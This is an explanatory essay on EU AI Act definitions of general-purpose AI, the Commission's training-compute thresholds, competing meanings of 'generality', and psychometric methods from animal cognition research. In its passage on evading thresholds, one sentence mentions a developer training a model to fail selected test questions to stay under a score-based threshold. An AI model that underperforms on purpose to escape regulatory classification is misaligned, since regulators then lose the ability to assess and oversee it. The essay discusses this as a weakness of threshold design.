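# Can regulation rest on a measurable line between narrow and general AI?

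## Why regulators want to tell narrow AI from general AI

Narrow AI performs competently on one kind of task, or on a few closely related kinds, while general-purpose AI can do many different kinds. Several laws now place duties on the companies that make general-purpose AI and leave narrow AI to other rules, so regulators need a way to tell the two apart. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two examples of models trained with the same amount of computation, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. One is trained on a broad range of text, as chatbots are, and the other is trained only to transcribe recorded speech. The Commission would probably treat the text model as general-purpose. It would exclude the transcription model, as long as transcribing is all that model does competently.

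Whether a model counts as general-purpose determines its maker's legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must write and update technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission exempts some openly released models from some of these duties. The company with the transcription model has none of them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from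 the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The case for regulating narrow and general AI separately starts from how developers build and test them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe a narrow system as one that begins with a task and data in which the right answers are already known. For example, a lender might want to use records of past loans to predict who will repay. The developer holds back some of the records and checks the system's predictions against them. An outside auditor knows what the system is for and roughly what inputs it will meet, and can repeat the check. Regulators spent a decade designing audits and impact assessments around systems like that. A chatbot model, by contrast, learns by filling in missing words in arbitrary text, which doesn't tie it to any particular use. One customer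 may use the model to screen job applicants, while another uses the same model to write children's stories.

Rules that suit one kind of system fit the other badly. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. The maker of a credit model could list the model's inputs, but it is hard to see what a chatbot's maker would disclose. The Commission also argues that companies that build other companies' general-purpose models into their products cannot meet their legal duties without knowing what those models do. Wang and colleagues accept that the two kinds of AI differ but doubt that the model is the right thing to regulate. They would aim most rules at uses and effects, and would rely on a model's technical features only as a last resort.

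### What a threshold has to do

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)*, written by a working group at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties.

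Regulators use a threshold to assign duties before anything has gone wrong. If they want safety tests before release, they have to decide in advance who must run them, whereas a court deciding liability after an accident can look at what happened. So it matters when the measured quantity becomes known. Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, but they learn what a model can do only after training it, and how many people use it only after release. If a duty covers the choice of training data, a developer who learns of it after launch is too late to comply.

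Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). People often confuse this total with a computer's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, training each of the Commission's two imaginary models would take about 5,300 of these chips a full week.

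A good threshold has to meet four requirements, and the most basic is that someone other than the regulated company can check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes from an earlier AI rule in New York that many companies may do nothing when they alone decide whether a rule covers them. Checking also requires an agreed method. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure, but no law prescribes a comparable procedure for generality.

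The threshold should also be hard to evade. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. They got the commercial traits they wanted and stayed outside the law, with risks that may be at least as large. A threshold is harder to evade when developers must give up something valuable to get under it. Heim and Koessler think this is true of training compute, because using less of it generally produces a less capable model. A threshold based on test scores looks easier to evade, since a developer could train a model to fail selected questions.

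Stability is harder to achieve. A company needs to know that its model will not change category from one month to the next, but a fixed number can become outdated as the technology changes. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) on a draft of the California text, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, partly because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute. If scores instead rank a model against its contemporaries, an unchanged model can move to a different category as other models change.

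Finally, the quantity must relate to the reason for the duty. Legislators who want to spare small firms can count employees, and those who fear that people will use models for cyberattacks can test models for that ability. When the quantity is a poor match for the reason, the rule covers the wrong systems. Wang and colleagues note that a compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot that needs little computation and include a climate model that needs a lot.

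Regulators nearly always settle for a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of one they care about but cannot measure directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* describes a chain of proxies in which training compute stands in for a model's capabilities, and capabilities stand in imperfectly for risk. The closer a quantity is to the reason for a legal duty, the harder it tends to be to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy (2025)* presents this as a trade-off between how well a metric predicts risk and how much it costs to obtain. A direct measure of generality is attractive because it might be closer than compute to what the law is about and still be available before release, but this assumes that generality is a single property.

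### Four meanings of "general"

The word covers at least four properties, and writers on AI often slide between them.

- *Breadth*: how many different kinds of task a system can do.
- *Level*: how hard the tasks are.
- *Evenness*: how few gaps there are in its performance.
- *Common cause*: whether one ability lies behind the many performances.

Five imaginary programs show how these can differ. Each number below is the hardest grade of problem, on a scale from 0 to 10, that the program reliably solves.

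| Program | Translation | Arithmetic | Chess | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Simple assistant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patchy chatbot | 9 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Bundle of four programs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Single reasoner | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The chess engine performs at a high level but has no breadth, while the simple assistant handles a broad range of tasks and does equally well on all of them, but at a low level. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that people readily imagine a brilliant specialist but seldom consider a system that can do a wide range of things, all of them simple. The patchy chatbot and the bundle both average 6, but the chatbot's average hides its near-total failure at chess.

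The last two rows of the table are identical, even though one system is four unrelated programs that share a menu and the other uses a single ability for all four tasks. The difference would show on a fifth kind of task that neither maker had planned for, where the bundle would score zero and the single reasoner might score some points. Uneven scores don't rule out a single ability either. The chatbot with uneven scores could use one ability for every task and simply have seen very little chess.

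Published definitions of generality measure different things. *Defining AI Agents (2026)*, a survey of criteria for AI agents, reports a dispute about breadth. Morris and colleagues sort systems into narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the binary and propose five grades. Their fourth grade is mastery of the majority of human cognitive task domains, so the scale combines breadth with level of skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence (2019)* separates a system's scope from the highest skill it could reach within that scope. *On the Measure of a Model (2025)* relates generality to evenness, meaning how success is spread over tasks of increasing difficulty. On such a measure, as *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks (2018)* illustrates, an agent that is flawless up to difficulty 5 is as general as one that is flawless only up to difficulty 2.

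Evenness is also hard to judge from task scores alone. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues construct two agents with the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks. Agent A looks more general because it scores above zero on every task, while agent B fails two completely. But when the questions are sorted by difficulty, agent B consistently solves the easy ones and does much worse on harder ones. Agent A misses questions at every difficulty and gets every question in one subject area wrong. They conclude that a fully general agent is one that covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty. Anyone who applies that definition must first decide how hard each question is.

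Which meaning of "general" a regulator needs depends on the duty. If the worry is that one model will end up inside thousands of products, it makes sense to measure breadth. If the worry is expert-level help with weapons, the level of ability matters, and a very narrow system might provide that help. Gaps in ability matter to a company that builds on a model and assumes that success at one task implies success at a similar one. Common cause matters for prediction, because a regulator can test a model on only so many tasks before release, and the scores are much better evidence about the untested ones if a single ability produced them all.

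### The same problem in animals

Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and mental abilities across species, have long wanted to know whether a clever animal has a domain-general ability, which it uses across unrelated kinds of problem, or a collection of separate skills that each serve one kind. A crow cannot explain how it solved a puzzle, so psychologists have to infer what sort of mind it has from its scores on tasks. The same difficulty arises in telling the bundle from the single reasoner.

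A regulator with a general-purpose model is in much the same position. The transcription model's training aim shows what it is for, but the chatbot is trained to predict words, which reveals little about whether it can plan a route. An evaluator therefore has to set it tasks and infer its abilities from the results. *Evaluating AI Evaluation (2024)* looks to the cognitive sciences for methods because researchers there have spent over a century devising ways to assess humans and other animals.

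Their basic instrument is the task battery, a fixed set of different tests that a researcher gives to the same individuals, species or models. A battery for ravens might include remembering where food is hidden, opening a latched box and choosing the larger of two quantities. The researcher then calculates a correlation for each pair of tests, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how the two sets of scores vary together. The correlation between memory and box-opening is positive if ravens with better memories also tend to be better at opening boxes, negative if they tend to be worse, and near zero if the two scores have no straight-line relation. A battery of five tests has ten such correlations. If all the correlations in a battery are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

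Charles Spearman found this pattern in human test scores and summarised what the scores shared in a single statistical dimension, the general factor, or *g*. We would expect a positive manifold if some common ability helped with every test, but whether it proves that such an ability exists is contested.

AI researchers' version of the single test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, very often multiple-choice, with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores of many models on many benchmarks form a table of the same shape as the one for ravens, which can be analyzed with the same statistics. A weakness of benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues stress, is that the tasks often bear little resemblance to what people do with the models.

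The comparison is also looser than the matching tables suggest, because a correlation describes a group of ravens rather than any one raven. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise point out that *g* is a feature of the population a researcher happened to sample and doesn't measure how general any one member is. Ravens at least belong to a species, whereas AI models form no natural population, and regulators have to classify them one at a time.

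## How laws define general-purpose AI and why they fall back on training compute

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model. A company can check much of the definition against its own records, such as whether it has put the model on the market, but the criteria for generality are harder to apply. Recitals 97 to 99, which are among the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, help to interpret those criteria but create no duties of their own.

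The sentence begins with "an AI model", which is only one part of a finished product. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft released for comment in April 2025, quotes recital 97, under which a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The duties therefore fall on the company that makes the model, even if its customers build every product that the public sees.

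The next clause mentions models that learn from a large amount of data by self-supervision, as chatbot models do when they fill in missing words. The clause opens with "including", so self-supervision is an example rather than a requirement. Recital 97 also lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The two most important conditions are that the model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct ...". Because the second condition is about what the model is "capable" of, not how it is used, a chatbot model doesn't become narrow when its only customer uses it to write recipes. The definition gives no number or standard of comparison for "competently" or "wide range". A model might be competent compared with an untrained person but not compared with a professional.

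"Distinct" is just as open to interpretation. An evaluator could count translation among the EU's 24 official languages as one task, or as 552 tasks, one for each ordered pair of languages. The definition also doesn't require even performance across tasks, so the patchy chatbot that fails almost completely at chess would qualify if it did enough other tasks well.

It isn't clear what "significant generality" adds to the requirement that a model perform a wide range of tasks. It might mean the same thing, or it might refer to a common ability behind the tasks. The European Commission formally treats the phrases as two conditions, since a model that fails either one doesn't count as general-purpose. Yet whenever the Commission excludes a model for lack of generality in its July 2025 guidelines, its reason is that the model performs a narrow set of tasks.

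The rest of the sentence does less to separate general models from narrow ones. Companies must be able to integrate the model into a variety of products, but a narrow transcription model also fits into phones, courtrooms and subtitling software. A model counts "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The European Commission takes this to include downloads, cloud services, and models that a company uses only internally if they are essential to a service it provides or affect people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. The definition leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

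Recital 98 comes closer to a measurement. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, "should be considered to display significant generality" if their developers trained them by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Legislators had thus already begun to use size as a proxy for generality, though they didn't specify how much data is a large amount. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models, because a model that produces text, audio, images or video can serve many tasks. The Commission based its test on these two recitals.

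### The Commission's indicative test

The European Commission considered but rejected applying Article 3(63) through a list of tasks that a general-purpose model must perform. It judged a precise list infeasible because the models' abilities and uses vary so much. It also wanted conditions that are simple to check, since many companies, including small ones, have to work out whether the law covers them. Benchmarks were an alternative, but the AI Office had called them "too immature" to support reliable criteria. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using them in the future.

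Under the indicative criterion that remains, a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (written or spoken), images from text, or video from text. Text includes computer code.

The Commission uses training compute as a single proxy for model size and the amount of data, because compute is roughly proportional to their product. The output condition relates more to breadth. The Commission argues that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It includes image and video generators on the weaker ground that they can produce many different pictures. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and defends it only as the most suitable approach for now.

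The draft compute figure, which the AI Office proposed in April 2025, was ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP. The office took this to be typical for models with a billion parameters. By July the Commission had removed several of the reference models behind that estimate, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research and the Commission thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The estimate from the remaining models was 10²³ FLOP. The change moved a text model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP from presumptively general to presumptively not general, although nobody had learned anything new about what such a model can do.

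### An override that needs the missing measurement

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, while a model that doesn't meet it is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has significant generality and can perform such a range of tasks competently. The guidelines include ten hypothetical models as examples, seven of which appear here.

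| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Does its output qualify? | Result of the test | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text model | 10²⁴ | Yes | General | Probably general |
| Text model with few abilities | 10²² | Yes | Not general | Not general |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | Yes, text | General | Not general |
| Music with lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes, sung words | General | Not general |
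| Sound effects | 10²⁴ | Yes, poor speech | General | Not general |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | Not general | Not general |
| Weather | 10²⁴ | No | Not general | Not general |

The chess and weather models are easy to classify. They were trained with ten times the necessary compute, but the test excludes them if they cannot produce language, or images or video from text, and their narrow range of tasks confirms the result. The music model is harder. Its songs have words, which the Commission counts as speech, so it meets the test for general-purpose AI. The Commission still excludes it because composing music from a prompt is a narrow set of tasks. The sound-effects model can also produce speech, but not well enough to stay consistent through a brief conversation.

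The override reverses the test in six of the ten examples. The Commission invented the examples to illustrate the boundary, so this isn't an error rate, but the six cases show what a company must do when its model is in doubt. Suppose the maker of the music model wants to know whether it must publish a summary of its training data. It can easily establish that it used 10²⁴ FLOP of compute and that the model generates singing, and both facts suggest a general-purpose model. The company then has to ask whether the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. To answer, it needs a way to divide activities into tasks, a standard of competence and a threshold for how many tasks count as a wide range. The Commission adopted the compute test because it couldn't supply these.

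Rebuttable presumptions are common in law, and the one in the guidelines works well for a transcription model, which anyone can see is narrow without a scale of generality. It works much less well for a model trained only on code. One evaluator could count coding as a single task, while another, looking at the same model with the same training compute, could separately list building a website, querying a medical database, simulating a bridge and finding a security flaw. The AI Office's draft said that the developer of such a model might rebut the presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks, but the final guidelines don't contain this example.

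The output condition also fits poorly with one of the Commission's examples. The Commission says that a model for sharpening low-resolution images meets the criterion because it can generate images, but the final criterion covers only images generated *from text*, and such a model may take no text. The example made sense in the draft, where any image output was enough. The override correctly excludes the model whether or not it meets the criterion, which shows how much the definition relies on the override.

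All six reversals go from general to narrow. The guidelines contain no example of a model that fails the test but is still general. The draft had one, a speech model that benchmarks showed to be about as versatile as general-purpose text models. Speech didn't count as a qualifying output at the time, so the AI Office relied on the benchmarks, although it had just called them too immature to be the basis for a reliable criterion. The guidelines now count speech as a qualifying output and no longer include the example.

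Companies can use the 10²³ figure as a starting point, but it is not a safe harbour. The guidelines are not binding, the Commission expects to assess models case by case, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A court would have to apply Article 3(63), which contains no compute figure.

### How to count the operations

For most language models the estimate takes one line. The European Commission gives the approximation

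C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a developer who goes through the same text twice counts it twice. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

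Take a model with one billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²² FLOP

The model falls just short of the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²³ FLOP, which is enough to cross it. Under the draft threshold of 10²² FLOP, fewer than 2 trillion tokens would have been enough.

The formula suits dense transformers, the common design that uses every parameter to process every token. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission does this for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations a second and an assumed 50% use of capacity, the total is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. If the Commission had assumed 45%, the total would have been 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the line.

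The rules allow for uncertainty of that size. A developer may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as it documents its assumptions. For the one-billion-parameter model, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²² to 1.17 × 10²³, a range that includes the threshold. Models far from the threshold are unaffected, and a measurement with a known error is still much better than any available measure of generality. Outsiders have a harder time telling which models are over the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, counted at least 201 models over it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack.

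The Commission based its compute threshold on eight real models, which it doesn't name, and the threshold classifies two of them in the opposite way from recital 98, which it is supposed to apply. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the recital's minimum of one billion. Its 3.3 trillion training tokens are a large amount of data by any ordinary standard, but its training compute was only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. The other has just 600 million parameters, well below the recital's minimum, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which brought its compute to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold. Neither the recital's criteria nor the compute threshold involves testing a model on any task.

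### Where compute and generality part

Training compute measures how much training a model has had, but not how varied that training was. Within one family of models, all trained on broad text, compute tends to rise with generality, because a larger model trained on more text usually handles more kinds of request. Compute is a less reliable proxy when a developer changes the kind of data, transfers ability from another model or uses more computation after training.

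Large specialist models, such as the weather model in the table, are the simplest case, and specialist models in biology can also grow large. The condition on output excludes many of these models, but it cannot exclude a specialist model that produces words, which is why the Commission needs its override for transcription.

Distillation causes the opposite error. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the parent, using the parent's answers as well as, or instead of, ordinary text. By the formula, training a distilled model with one billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. The European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent, even if that was 10²⁵ FLOP, so the small model stays below the threshold however wide a range of tasks it has learned from the parent.

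One reason to exclude the parent's training compute is that a tiny model distilled only to sort email would otherwise have a total of more than 10²⁵ FLOP and look like one of the most general systems in the world. But the total doesn't track what the small model can do, whether or not it includes the parent's compute. Distillation also weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that developers have to give up capability to get under a compute threshold, since a developer with access to a strong parent model gives up less.

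The rule for companies that adapt other companies' models has a similar problem. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork. But the rule doesn't measure the adaptation's effect on the model's abilities, so a company that used little compute to make a model competent at many new tasks would have none of a provider's duties.

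Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers, because for the 10²³ test the European Commission counts only operations that contribute directly to changing the model's parameters. A developer can let a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. A model with one billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10⁹ operations for each token it produces, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹² operations and one that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. The longer effort may solve problems that the short answer gets wrong.

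Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act concerns what a model is "capable" of, but a model may be competent at thirty kinds of task with a large compute budget for each answer and at only ten with a small one. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify a budget. An evaluator who wanted to replace training compute with a direct test of capability would have to choose one, and the choice could decide whether the model counts as general-purpose.

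### The second line, at 10²⁵

The AI Act itself uses a compute figure for a different purpose, to help identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that figure after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The maker of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, in addition to the ordinary duties.

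Here, compute is a proxy for a model's level of capability, not its breadth. The European Commission's count also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used for all 100. It doesn't count compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since that data may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the internet. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data but report different totals, if one generated the data privately and the other got it from a public website.

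A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In the same notice, it may argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This override is easier to justify than the one for generality, because the Act lets regulators assess high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and sets out a procedure for disputes.

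A fixed threshold doesn't suit a definition that refers to the most advanced models of the day, and the Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The following spring, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

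The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but law firms and parliamentary researchers have not listed either compute figure among the changes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from 30 July, lists new deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, and gives 10²³ FLOP as the current indicative threshold. The firm dates the European Commission's guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, since the Commission's download page in late August still dated them 18 July 2025 and offered no newer version.

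Enforcement therefore began in August 2026 with the original numbers, though companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Besides the powers that Stan described, the Commission can now demand information and require a company to reduce a model's risks. These powers are broad enough for the Commission to test a disputed model itself, but it has no agreed test of generality. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet asked Europe's standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models.

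Even the compute figures, which are easier to audit than generality, depend largely on what companies report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use.

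### Definitions outside the EU

Few governments have copied the European approach. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined laws, official guidance, strategies and bills from places that matter to AI regulation but have no company training frontier models, including the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI or a close equivalent, such as generative AI, with 52 definitions in all.

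Just over two-thirds of the 52 definitions don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many list kinds of content instead. In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions, the definitions cover a model if it fits a written description, produces a certain kind of content, or both. Singapore, one of the fifteen, has five definitions, none of them in binding law. Together they refer to a variety of tasks, training on unlabelled data and use as a foundation for other systems. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan each have a single definition, of generative AI, which depends entirely on what a system produces.

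A definition based on output is easy to apply, and it avoids the Commission's circular override because it doesn't depend on generality. But it may include narrow systems and leave out general ones. A program that only writes songs is generative AI, while a system that handled a hundred kinds of planning problem but generated no text, sound or pictures might not be. Such a definition makes sense for rules on labelling AI-generated content, where the output is the reason for the rule, but is a poor fit for duties that exist because one model can end up in thousands of products.

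Apart from the EU, only South Korea adds a quantitative trigger and lets officials designate a model. It also considers how people use a system. Schwab and colleagues compare every definition with six features. Together, Korea's four definitions cover large scale, unlabelled training data, advanced performance and high impact, but none refers to a variety of tasks. Korean regulators can therefore use compute to identify large and advanced models without claiming that it measures generality. Only the EU covers all six features, partly because the researchers drew on the AI Act when they chose them.

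American law is outside the survey, but Schwab and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 for comparison. The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk and a thousand times the Commission's figure for generality. Borderline cases like the transcription model would be hard to find at that scale, unless someone spent an enormous sum training a specialized model. The question of generality is therefore less pressing, but it remains because the threshold applies only to foundation models.

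Of the twenty binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues found, only five define general-purpose AI or something like it: the EU's AI Act, two Korean instruments, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. The researchers regard this as a weakness, since governments define the category most often in guidance and strategies, where definitions have little legal effect. A more favourable reading, close to Wang and colleagues' preference for regulating uses, is that many of the other fifteen don't need a definition. They place duties on online platforms, buyers of AI or firms that a regulator already supervises, and officials can identify those without deciding how general a model is. However, such rules seldom apply to developers. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample with a binding duty on developers to evaluate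 their models.

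## How psychologists infer general ability in animals from a set of tasks

The European Commission can override its compute test when a model lacks "significant generality", but it has no procedure for establishing that. Comparative psychologists investigate a closely related question by giving animals a battery of tasks, correlating the scores and calculating what percentage of the variation in performance a single dimension can account for. That percentage is easy to overinterpret without knowing how it is derived.

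### From test scores to a first component

Researchers first choose tasks from different domains, such as memory, navigation and problem solving. Ideally the tasks also differ in the senses, movements and rewards they involve, because anything else they have in common can make the scores rise and fall together. In *Assessing Reliability, Heritability and General Cognitive Ability*, Galsworthy, Paya-Cano and colleagues (2005) compared earlier experiments on six groups of mice. The average correlation between tasks was 0.36 to 0.40 in the three groups where every task relied on the same motive, such as escaping from water, and 0.12 to 0.22 in the three groups where the motives varied. Some of the apparent general ability in the first three groups may therefore have come from differences in motivation, such as how strongly each mouse disliked swimming.

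Psychologists then give many animals the same set of tasks. Galsworthy and colleagues calculate that a researcher needs 194 animals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and few animal studies are that large. The mix of animals also affects the correlations. In the group's first experiment, on 84 mice, males did better than females on nearly every task, which is enough to produce positive correlations even if the tasks are unrelated within each sex.

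The researcher then converts each set of scores to a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reverses measures such as time taken so that a higher number always means better performance. Next, the researcher correlates the scores from every pair of tasks.

Principal component analysis summarizes those correlations by finding the weighted sum of the task scores that varies most from one animal to the next, called the first component. A task's *loading* is its correlation with this component. If all the loadings are positive, an animal with a high score on the component has tended to do well across the battery. Unrelated tasks can all load in the same direction by chance, and Galsworthy and colleagues give the probability of this for *k* tasks as 0.5 to the power of *k* − 1, which is one in sixteen for five tasks.

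A related method, factor analysis, models only the variation that tasks share. The two often give similar results on animal data, and researchers tend to call the leading dimension from either a general factor. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) warns that such methods can produce spurious results when misapplied.

Finally, each animal can receive its own score. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, a study of mice, describes this factor score as similar to an average of the animal's standardised task scores, weighted towards tasks with higher loadings. The score is relative to the other animals in the sample, so the same mouse would get a lower score in a quicker group.

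### What the percentage means

The figure that researchers usually report is the first component's share of the total variance, where variance is a measure of how widely scores spread. After standardisation every task has a variance of 1, so *k* tasks have a total variance of *k*. Suppose that every pair of tasks has the same positive correlation, *r*. The first component then gives all the tasks equal weight, and its variance is 1 from the tasks themselves plus *r* for each of the *k* − 1 other tasks that a task correlates with. Dividing by the total gives

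share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If five tasks are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the share is 1/5, or 20%. The largest of five components always accounts for at least a fifth of the variance. A share of 38% on five tasks implies that 1 + 4*r* = 1.9, so *r* is about 0.23. The table gives the share for batteries of different sizes.

| Correlation between tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 15 tasks |
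|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.225 | 48% | 38% | 30% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% | 53% |

A correlation of 0.225 between two tasks means that scores on one account for only 5% of the variance in the other (the square of the correlation), so the 38% share does not mean that one ability governs more than a third of what the animals do. Combining tasks improves prediction. If a sixth task correlated with each of the first five at the same level, the sum of the five scores would account for about 13% of the variance in the sixth, which is still a poor basis for predicting how a particular animal will do on something new.

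The table also shows the risk of applying one cut-off to batteries of different sizes. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* follows the convention that a general factor exists if all tasks load positively and the first component accounts for more than 30% of the variance. Three unrelated tasks would meet the 30% condition, while fifteen tasks with an average correlation of 0.225 would probably fall short of it. The wild mice's first component accounted for 20.4% of the variance, one task loaded in the opposite direction from the rest, and no two tasks were significantly correlated, so the study's finding of no general factor doesn't depend on the 30% cut-off.

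Real correlations are never all equal, and when they differ, the formula gives the smallest share the first component could have for a given average correlation. In their first experiment, Galsworthy and colleagues used four pieces of apparatus and found an average correlation of 0.21 and a first component of 41%, as the formula predicts. In the second, on 167 mice and seven pieces of apparatus, the average was 0.07 and the share was 22 to 23%, compared with the formula's minimum of 20%. The share fell partly because the battery was larger, though the fall could be mistaken for a failed replication. When they reanalyzed the second experiment with only the original four pieces of apparatus, the share rose to 31%, compared with the 25% that four unrelated tasks would have given.

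### Results within a species

The best-known animal battery comes from Louis Matzel's laboratory at Rutgers University. *Individual differences in the expression of a general learning ability in mice* (Matzel, Han and colleagues, 2003) reports how 56 mice performed on five learning tasks. The mice had to learn a route through a maze, find a hidden platform in a pool, use smells to locate food, associate a signal with a mild shock, and stay on a ledge because stepping down had unpleasant consequences. All ten correlations between pairs of tasks were positive, though only two were statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.22, and the first component accounted for 38% of the variance.

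Later work with the same battery has replicated the result. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports on two separate groups of 30 mice. The first factor accounted for 41 to 42% of the variance in each group, and its structure was very similar to that in an earlier analysis of 241 animals. This consistency is better evidence than a high percentage in one small sample, because chance correlations would differ from group to group.

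Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind?* that mouse batteries consist almost entirely of spatial tasks, which would naturally correlate. This objection applies well to a set of mazes and swimming pools, but less to Matzel's battery, which includes learning a warning signal or a smell, tasks that have little to do with finding one's way.

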